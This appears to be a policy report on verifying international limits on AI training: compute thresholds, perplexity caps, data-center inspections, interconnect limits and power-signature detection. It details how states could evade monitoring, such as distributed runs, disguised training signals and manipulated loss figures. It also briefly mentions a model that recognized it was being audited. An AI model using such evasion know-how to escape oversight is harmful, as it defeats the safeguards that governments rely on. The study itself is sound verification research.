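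A ban at 10²⁷ operations leaves developers much more room because it restrains only the very largest projects. A government can also look for a few enormous clusters instead of thousands of small ones. However, anything dangerous built with less computation remains legal. A state convinced that 10²⁵ operations could produce superintelligence would therefore find the higher limit useless, while a state that doubts this would see the lower one as a ban on ordinary business.

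The lower limits are also much harder to verify. Baker and colleagues' scheme could cover a threshold of 10²⁵, but a ban at 10²⁴ would require inspectors to notice a few hundred chips instead of thousands.

Scher and colleagues deal with this by requiring any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to operate in a monitored facility. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single unmonitored cluster could not break the ban in any useful time. But it could reach the lower threshold of 10²² in about 18 days, and a violator might try to combine many such clusters.

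Their declarations would be far more intrusive than those in Daley's case. Before any run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to give an international technical body supervised access to all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the US and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The developer could use only methods on an approved list and would have to hand over copies of the partly trained model on request. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but they could remember what they had read. A leading laboratory would have to disclose so much that the arrangement makes sense only if both countries have already stopped competing at the frontier.

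### What counts toward the total

A threshold also needs rules for adding up computation, because a developer can build a model in several stages. Under the rules in *Keep the Future Human*, a model adapted from an older one inherits the older model's total. If a company trains a base model with 9×10²⁵ operations and then uses 2×10²⁵ to improve it, the finished model counts as 1.1×10²⁶, even though neither stage reaches 10²⁶. The same rules cover distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, so the small model's total includes the larger model's.

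Scher and colleagues instead set a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model. Without this limit, a developer could keep improving a powerful model that predates the treaty. They also count either the operations performed or their equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching number formats.

Experiments are harder to count. *Keep the Future Human* does not count the computation used for trial models that developers reject, which is reasonable if the total is meant to describe the finished model. But a laboratory could use an enormous amount of computation to find better methods and declare only the modest run that uses them. A rival watching the data center would see months of heavy activity that the laboratory had not declared.

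### Efficiency gains

How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends on how fast developers cut the computation that a given capability requires. If that computation falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it is:

**computation needed = original computation ÷ *gᵗ***

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that *g* is about six. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3×10²⁴ in two years, and the number of H100s needed to reach it in 90 days would fall from about 32,000 to about 900. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold gains a year, which would reduce the requirement to about 1.1×10²⁵ operations and 3,600 chips. On either estimate, within two years a declaration rule written today would no longer cover a repeat of today's largest projects.

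Governments could lower the threshold on a schedule, but algorithms improve unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Their proposed treaty would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the US and China both agreed to keep it. They would also ban much research on better algorithms, because they doubt that limits on computation can hold without such a ban.

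Daley's agreement, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, would not have required Anthropic to declare most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Their compute totals are below that level, even though backslashN notes that the totals include training after the first stage.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, 机器之心 reports. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This weakens the case for declaring individual runs more than the case for monitoring chips. A rival may learn more from a developer's total computation over a year than from its largest run.

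### Computation at the time of use

Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Because this can add new capabilities without a new training run, Daley treats training compute as a useful warning sign only in the near term.

The effect is especially large for intelligence recursion, which consists mostly of running models. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 3×10²⁵ operations to train and about 10¹² operations, two for each parameter, to produce a token. At only 10% utilization, 10,000 H100s would produce about a million tokens per second, enough to run 10,000 copies of the model at 100 tokens per second each. If the model were a competent AI researcher, its owner could begin a recursion on that cluster without declaring anything under a 10²⁶ rule.

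Some proposals therefore limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a training run. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the peak rate of 100,000 H100s. Miotti and colleagues propose 10¹⁹, about the peak rate of the cluster in the example. Scher and colleagues mainly try to stop dangerous models from being trained, because they expect controls on use to require more invasive measures.

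### Perplexity as an alternative

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a yardstick that would register better algorithms as well as more computation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. At each point in a test text it has not seen, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens:

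**log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln(probability of each correct token)**

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.69, compared with about 0.92 for a model that gives each a probability of 0.4. Log-perplexity is the same as the loss, so lower is better.

Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a prediction of further transformative capabilities as models enter a window of about 0.68 to 0.70, and a proposal that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's strongest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, stood at 0.761 and an unreleased one at 0.732.

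Developers can't avoid a perplexity limit, as they can a compute threshold, by using an algorithm that halves their training compute. Perplexity also responded strongly to recent progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

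Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The most damaging is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capabilities. According to figures in 机器之心, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

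Another objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, for example, or train the model partly on a different objective. Customers wouldn't mind, because they pay for the finished product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble with a developer that changed its training objective and claimed a good scientific reason.

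Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit would push laboratories toward smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models behaved better in an automated audit, and misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. For a deterrence threshold, the shift itself matters more, because a government would be monitoring the training of the base model while its rival made most of its progress in reinforcement learning.

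Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because a flawed standard would slow development and could improve over time. But they warn that developers would keep discovering better methods while the limit stopped them from using these in training. A company that later broke the limit could advance very quickly. If this happened between rival states, the other side would have less time after the first sign of a violation to decide whether to attack before a dangerous model existed.

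### Whether a rival could check the figure

Perplexity figures from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 200, or 0.2 per character, so they predict the passage equally well, although the second looks better per token. Inspectors could compare loss per character instead.

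They would also need a common test. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample was small. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. The inspected state would then have to run the test on the base model, before reinforcement learning, and inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had weakened the model first.

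A more serious problem is that the inspecting state may not know whether the right model was measured. A government could submit an honest measurement of its second-best model and keep the best one at another site. Training compute leaves physical evidence because someone has to buy and power the chips, but low perplexity does not. The inspecting state could trust the figure only if it could link the model to a declared training run and account for how the remaining chips had been used. Perplexity measurements would therefore supplement compute declarations rather than replace them.

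Detecting manipulation would also expose developers' secrets. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to read the developer's training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. American companies might allow an auditor they trusted to do this, but a Chinese inspector would learn the methods that make a small training run as good as a large one, which are now among a laboratory's most valuable assets.

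Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees. These evaluators could examine the unreleased models most likely to contribute to a recursion. Neither a compute declaration nor a perplexity score can identify those models. The evaluators' findings would help prevent a false alarm abroad only if a rival government believed them or had its own people on site.

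## Inspectors and chip counts at declared data centers

Governments could begin visiting each other's data centers sooner than they could adopt most other verification measures, because inspections depend more on permission than on new technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its research, visits like those under the START nuclear treaties could begin almost immediately. The full study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes what the inspectors would do. It assumes an opposing government that possesses the chips and may spend billions of dollars on hiding a violation.

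### From declaration to repeat visits

Each country first declares which of its data centers house AI chips. Owners enter their chips in a registry and update it whenever they sell or move any. Inspectors can then check the registry, but its initial entries are hard to trust. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make them.

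Inspectors then visit the site and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Suppose a data center has declared 10,000 chips, but 500 are no longer there. A sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 50 are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 600 for the same chance.

Sampling chips from the registry can reveal that an operator has moved some elsewhere. Inspectors have to search the building to find unregistered chips, since these can't appear in the sample. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) practice of design information verification, in which inspectors check a facility against its declared design. In a data center, they would look for hidden rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster.

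The count also depends on the chips' identifiers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors catalog them and compare them with the declared inventory. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state could defeat basic serial numbers, for example by putting a missing chip's number on a broken one. A secret cryptographic key inside each chip would be harder to copy, as would a "physical unclonable function", which identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing variations. They estimate that reliable versions would take one to three years.

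Checking for tampering matters most when the agreement relies on special equipment, such as chips that report their location. Inspectors can seal the hardware or put it in tamper-evident packaging. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the enclosure, but it doesn't show what they did inside or stop them from doing it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that most such measures would not compromise the inspected state's security. Cameras, acoustic detectors and accelerometers can detect that someone is handling a server without picking up what it is computing.

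Without monitoring between visits, an operator could move chips the day after the inspectors left. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, and that all equipment pass through a few gates that both sides watch. If the cameras and gates work, the last count remains valid until the next visit.

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at first and then return only occasionally, for replacements of failed or outdated hardware, random checks, and challenge inspections. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place that one party suspects. Hardware replacement needs particular care because it gives the operator a legitimate reason to open sealed equipment and carry chips through the gates.

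### What a correct chip count leaves open

Inspectors could complete all of these steps and still not know whether the rival had crossed the threshold, because a chip count shows the most a site could compute in a given time but not what its chips are doing. At their peak rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so an inspecting state that trusts the count can rule out a run of that size at that site in less time.

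Scher and Thiergart use the ceiling to exclude sites that are too small to matter, so inspectors can concentrate on the rest. This is risky because several data centers can train one model together. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could replace a single site with 100,000. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it. MIRI likewise warns that monitoring only large data centers encourages cheaters to spread their training across small ones. Lowering the size threshold for inspections would close this gap but add many more buildings to the list.

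To learn what the chips are doing, the inspecting state needs other evidence, such as activity records, power readings or network traffic. Inspectors could also read the code as it runs. Scher and Thiergart note that this would take no major research, since greater access can substitute for more advanced technology. However, they think code and model weights could become some of a government's most closely guarded secrets, comparable to the locations of its nuclear weapons.

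### Limits on links between chips

An alternative to reading code is to connect the chips so that they can run models but cannot efficiently train large ones. Developers train a large model by dividing the data among many groups of chips, which must repeatedly combine their results. A group that only answers users' questions communicates much less, because it just receives and sends text.

Scher and Thiergart illustrate the difference with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. They divide a data center into "pods" of 128 H100s. Chips in the same pod communicate at full speed, but the links between pods are slow. During ordinary training, each pod would have to send out an adjustment for every parameter, at two bytes each, about every 6.2 seconds:

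**405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second**

A pod that is running the model reads at most about 40,000 tokens per second, and each token takes up 17 bits:

**40,000 × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second**

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication. Developers can narrow the gap by letting each pod train longer before it shares results and by compressing what it sends. From experiments on smaller models, Scher and Thiergart estimate that each method could reduce communication about a hundredfold. If the savings multiplied, training would need about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which leaves enough room for text and would make even this efficient form of training about 100 times slower. They present the limit as an illustration and describe the adjustment for distributed training as a large source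 of error.

A violator might instead give each pod a few of the model's layers and pass intermediate results from one pod to the next. In the paper's example, the cap would limit training by this method to about 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, it would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

The main attraction is that inspectors only have to check cables and switches, and cameras can watch these between visits. Nobody has to see the model, its code or its data. Scher and Thiergart believe governments could put such limits in place within two years.

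The limits have several practical drawbacks:

- At 125 kilobytes per second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. Operators would need a switch that briefly restores the fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours.
- Images, audio and video take up more data than text, so a strict limit could prevent legitimate services from producing them.
- A hidden radio link could bypass the cables. A connection of 500 megabits per second, similar to that of a 5G phone, might be enough for distributed training, so each pod may need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
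- A government that abandoned the agreement could quickly reconnect the pods.

Pods could share their training results whenever the switch was open, but this loophole would become serious only if distributed training improved greatly. At Llama's pace, each pod would complete about 28,000 training steps in 48 hours. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, pods shared results after 500 steps at most, and a model with about a billion parameters already did somewhat worse at that interval.

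A threshold based on intelligence recursion has a more basic problem, because the slow links still let operators run models, which is most of what a recursion requires. The 10,000 copies in the earlier example, divided among 78 pods, would produce about 27 kilobytes of text per pod per second, well below the limit. A single pod could also perform about 4×10²³ operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, which is enough for many experiments and four times what the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow for further training of an existing model.

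Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that the limits might barely slow developers if they came to spend most of their computation on generating synthetic data. The growth of reinforcement learning, which also involves running models a great deal, makes this weakness more pressing. Harack and colleagues classify restrictions on how chips are arranged as blunt mechanisms. Such restrictions reveal little about the inspected state's work, but they hamper permitted activities and probably cannot enforce a complete ban on very large models.

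### Precedents from arms control

Past treaties offer some guidance on who should inspect and how. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyzes a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. The analysis, which came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, sorts the mechanisms by who carried out the inspections: the states themselves, an organization created by the treaty, or an existing organization.

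Bilateral treaties used the states' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47% of the time. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, at 8 to 9 times the rate of states inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that a multilateral AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring by a new organization, with visits as a backup.

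The pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show that institutions are better at catching violations. They may use more remote monitoring because of what they monitor. The IAEA, for example, monitors nuclear material that can stay in one place for years, which suits cameras and seals. The comparison also raises a problem for the US and China, because most bilateral treaties have relied on visiting officials, while AI chips seem to need the continuous monitoring more common among institutions. The jointly governed secretariat in Daley's proposal would be an unusual combination of a bilateral treaty and an institution.

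States have monitored each other continuously before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Soviet city of Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and the arrangement lasted thirteen years.

Scher and Thiergart cite START's rules for continuous monitoring as a precedent for guarding the gates of data centers. Inspections work well, as they did under START, when the treaty restricts the same objects that inspectors count. A government that counts its rival's missiles learns much of what it wants to know, but after counting chips it must still find out how the rival is using them.

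The Open Skies Treaty is a useful model for the cameras. It capped the resolution of photographs at about 30 centimeters, so each government knew beforehand how much detail a flight could capture. Inspectors and operators could agree on cameras sharp enough to show someone removing a server but too coarse to make the text on a screen legible.

In nuclear safeguards, a modest number of visits can cover many places. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or two to three per facility. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* explains that IAEA inspectors check seals to find out whether anyone has moved or used nuclear material without declaring it. Because of these seals, inspectors don't have to start from nothing on each visit.

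The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a right to inspect may go unused. Its members can demand a challenge inspection of another member, but only by openly accusing it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great-power patron. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger a visit. Governments would not have to make an accusation, but they would first have to agree on what counts as unusual. A sensitive trigger would also send inspectors to many compliant sites.

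### How many visits are enough

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the US wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year while the US asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

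Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could tolerate, not on seismology, and both knew that inspectors could also spy. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, Daley argues that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Technical evidence narrows the choice, because instruments have detection limits and evasion has costs, but politicians decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

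The test-ban debate also shows how politicians can use a real technical problem selectively. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Scientists could improve the estimates of how hard evasion would be, but they could not determine how much risk of it a government should accept.

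The same problem would arise with a quota of visits to data centers. Suppose a country has declared 50 sites and is carrying out a forbidden run at one of them. If inspectors choose different sites at random, three visits a year have a 6% chance of including that site, and seven have a 14% chance. If the run lasts 90 days and leaves no evidence, the chances fall to about 1.5% and 3.5%.

Inspectors would do much better with other evidence to guide them, as they would have had in 1963. If satellite images and power records narrowed the search to ten suspicious sites, and evidence of the run survived until the inspectors came, three visits would have a 30% chance of reaching the right one and seven would have a 70% chance. If inspectors at the right site recognized the violation only half the time, the chances of detection would fall to 15% and 35%.

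No calculation can establish whether a 35% chance of detection is adequate. It might deter a government that would lose a multibillion-dollar data center if caught, but a rival that expects one missed violation to leave it permanently dominated may consider even 70% far too low. That rival will probably also want to limit visits to its own sites. The two sides would do better to negotiate a required chance of detection within a set time, then calculate the number of visits from the number of sites and the quality of the other evidence. Cameras and seals could reduce the number of visits needed, while requiring smaller sites to be declared would increase it.

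Daley suggests that experts from both countries test possible evasion methods together before either government commits to a position. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, and negotiators later built its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That process took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

### Cost, staff and time

Inspections would probably be cheap compared with the data centers themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting advanced AI chips would be no more than that of IAEA verification. A small number of sites had most of the computing power. In the ranking the paper used, the 500th most powerful data center had only 0.16% of the capacity of the first. The estimate allowed for growth in the number of large sites, and governments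 could also limit how many they authorized.

The cost depends heavily on the minimum size of site that inspectors must cover. Scher and Thiergart consider registering every data center that uses more than one megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. Thousands or tens of thousands of data centers may be that large, and although many contain no AI chips, somebody would have to confirm this. The IAEA's 1,300 facilities would then be a poor guide to the cost.

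Finding qualified inspectors may be harder than paying for them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors. Paying the same number of AI inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, far less than the billions that companies spend on a large data center. But inspectors could leave to work for the companies they inspect, taking what they have learned with them. Counting chips requires fewer AI specialists than examining code does, so governments could begin with less specialized staff.

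Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could make a few key data centers verifiable in about one year. More robust systems covering more computing power would take one to three years of intense effort. These estimates go beyond chip counts to checks on whether computations follow agreed rules. Monitoring equipment installed outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and deploy.

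Both of their approaches also require a neutral data center, which the two governments would jointly control and use to check sensitive records without reading each other's secrets. Harack and colleagues say that construction could start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to its security problems and are not certain that anyone can build one. One year is therefore closer to a best case. Scher and Thiergart's estimates are broadly similar but not independent, since Scher also contributed to the Oxford report. Both teams assume strong political support, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the US response to the September 11 attacks.

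Governments can start preparing before any agreement exists. Harack and colleagues advise them to track AI chips now and to keep AI data centers away from advanced weapons, so that they could later admit inspectors without exposing military secrets. Waiting for a crisis would be much riskier, because if a recursion took six months, a one-year crash program that began when the recursion was discovered would finish too late.

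## Power meters and network recordings

Inspectors could attach their own instruments to the power and data cables of a declared data center to learn what its chips are doing. The chips could also report their own activity, but the inspecting state would then rely on hardware that its rival may have designed, built or altered. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

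Inspectors can add outside instruments to existing data centers. Engineers can also design these instruments mainly for security, whereas AI chip companies compete on speed and have little reason to delay a product for extra checks.

The inspected state worries that a meter or recorder might contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two governments agree on one simple, published design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limit what the rest can transmit. The inspecting state would seal its devices in tamper-evident enclosures. The most precise monitoring might need one instrument per chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be far cheaper but produce larger errors.

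### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide the possible sources of evidence into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, would be enough to answer all four of their questions about declared and undeclared work.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers and flaws that nobody can repair |
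| Network taps | Devices copy data moving between chips or servers, and analysts compare it with the declared work | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and other physical signals, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Large margins of error and the need for a separate secure cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
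| Interviews | Inspectors question employees on agreed topics | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The layers that depend on people need little new technology, so governments could start with them. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses: published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. However, Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved, and an intelligence recursion would do so when witnesses were most needed.

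Several layers of verification are much stronger than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers has a 60% chance of revealing a violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6%. If all three depend on the same faulty chip, that chance could still be 40%. This is a good reason to combine outside instruments with human sources. One layer can also protect another, because tampering with a meter may require help from employees who could report it.

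Extra layers also produce more false alarms. Three independent layers that each wrongly flag 5% of compliant sites would together flag about 14%. A government that treated any single alarm as proof would be more likely to attack by mistake with each layer it added. It would do better to check one layer's alarm against the others. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome responses: a request for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of a cluster, and partial penalties.

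### How much computation a power reading leaves unexplained

Chips use energy for every operation they perform, so a power meter should give some idea of how much they have computed. The basic relationship is:

**energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead**

The overhead is the energy the equipment uses without computing anything. Inspectors could calculate the exact number of operations if the overhead and the energy per operation were fixed, but both vary. A chip that uses 100 joules for computing has performed 10¹⁴ operations at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, but only half as many at two picojoules each. Inspectors would see the same reading in both cases, so they can only calculate a range.

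Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation varies on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. They ran one type of calculation, multiplying large tables of numbers, in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Number format changed the energy the most, by a factor of 13.5. The values in the tables changed it by a factor of 1.9, and memory use by only 4%.

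The range narrows if inspectors can confirm which number format the declared work used. For 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, the energy per operation was between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues also measured an A100 in several idle states, where it drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. After they allowed for a 5% error in the readings, this overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. They then added known amounts of extra work to a ten-second period and found that each extra operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

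These measurements give an upper limit on the hidden work that a meter reading could leave unexplained. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work occupies. The hidden work, as a fraction of the same capacity, has to satisfy two limits:

**energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26**

**time limit = (1 − *h*) × 2**

The energy limit comes from uncertainty about the declared work, and the 0.26 also includes uncertainty about the overhead. The time limit is the capacity that the declared work leaves free, doubled because the study measures capacity in 16-bit operations and an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where the two limits meet and inspectors cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

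The true worst case may be lower, because the calculation assumes the least favorable value for every uncertain quantity, and a real schedule might never combine all of those values. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues produced pairs of runs that used the same energy although one did extra work. The largest amount of extra work was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the actual limit for this meter lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

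Inspectors in this model raise an alarm only when a reading exceeds the most energy the declared work could have needed. This rule protects a compliant state from false alarms but lets many violations go undetected.

### Narrowing the range

If inspectors re-run the declared work on their own chips and measure its energy use, the worst-case unexplained share falls from 1.16 to 0.34. To achieve this, they need to know the clock speed of the inspected chips, because a chip's voltage changes with its clock speed and affects the energy per operation. No method that inspectors could deploy today provides the clock speed, and without it the worst case is about 1.

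Kimpson and colleagues reach their lowest main figure, 0.059, by adding two assumptions. The first is that any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two language-model computations they measured on real text. The second is that the chip has the overhead of a busy chip, not a cold one. Both are plausible for a rival training a useful model, but inspectors have not checked either, so 0.059 should not be treated as the accuracy of a power meter.

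At their peak rate, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6×10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The table applies the A100 results to this cluster to show what these shares mean for a threshold.

| What inspectors know or assume | Unexplained share of capacity | Hidden operations possible in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter reading and number format | 1.16 | 3.0×10²⁵ | 1 day | 100 days |
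| Also clock speed and the energy cost of the declared work | 0.34 | 8.8×10²⁴ | 3.4 days | 340 days |
| Also the two assumptions about hidden work and overhead | 0.059 | 1.5×10²⁴ | 20 days | 5.4 years |

Power metering could not enforce a ban at 10²⁴ operations on a cluster of this size. Even with every condition in place, the unexplained work after 30 days would be one and a half times the limit, and with only the meter and the number format it would be 30 times. A threshold of 10²⁶ is much easier to monitor, since the chip count alone rules out this cluster crossing it within 30 days. The meter becomes useful over longer periods and at larger sites. With 100,000 H100s, reaching 10²⁶ operations unnoticed would take from about 10 days to about six and a half months.

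These figures are only a rough guide. Newer chips may use different amounts of energy for the same work, and Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a formula for a whole facility, where the operator can divide the declared work among many chips. They also took their readings from the A100's built-in counter. An outside meter would have its own errors and would include the electricity used for cooling and power conversion.

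### Recognizing training

A power signal can also indicate what kind of work is under way. If a state has declared that a site only serves users, evidence of a training run there would justify questions, even if nobody knew the run's size.

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a building's supply could pick up this rhythm. Their software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next. They borrowed the technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

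In simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to conceal. It also wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute periods in which the site mainly served users. The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, each compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by accumulating evidence over many periods. They set the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% per run and tested the two kinds of concealment that had worked best against their software. Within a day, they caught every run that used one kind and 87% of those that used the other, which also increased the computation needed for training by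 93% in a small-scale experiment. If inspectors restarted the test every day at 50 compliant sites, they would still expect about 18 false alarms a year.

The main reason for caution is that the results come from a simulation, and nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a large data center. Some ordinary work, such as processing large batches of prompts, has a rhythm similar to that of training. A site permitted to do small training runs would also produce this rhythm, and the software cannot determine the size of a run. The method would also miss most of an intelligence recursion, because the software classifies running models, as opposed to training them, as harmless.

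Instruments closer to the chips provide more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings per second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Software trained to distinguish between training, running a model and other work was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it. The most useful signal was the drop in power during each training step when the chip adjusts the model's parameters.

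Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the software on each disguise after the software had learned from the other three. It detected three of them at least 99% of the time but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised that figure to at least 98%. The lower result is more relevant to arms control, because a government that cheats may use a disguise that inspectors have never studied.

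In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried an approach in which inspectors first record the declared work on the inspected chips, and their software later flags anything that looks different. Inspectors therefore do not need to anticipate disguises. In a test on one H200 with a small model, the software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

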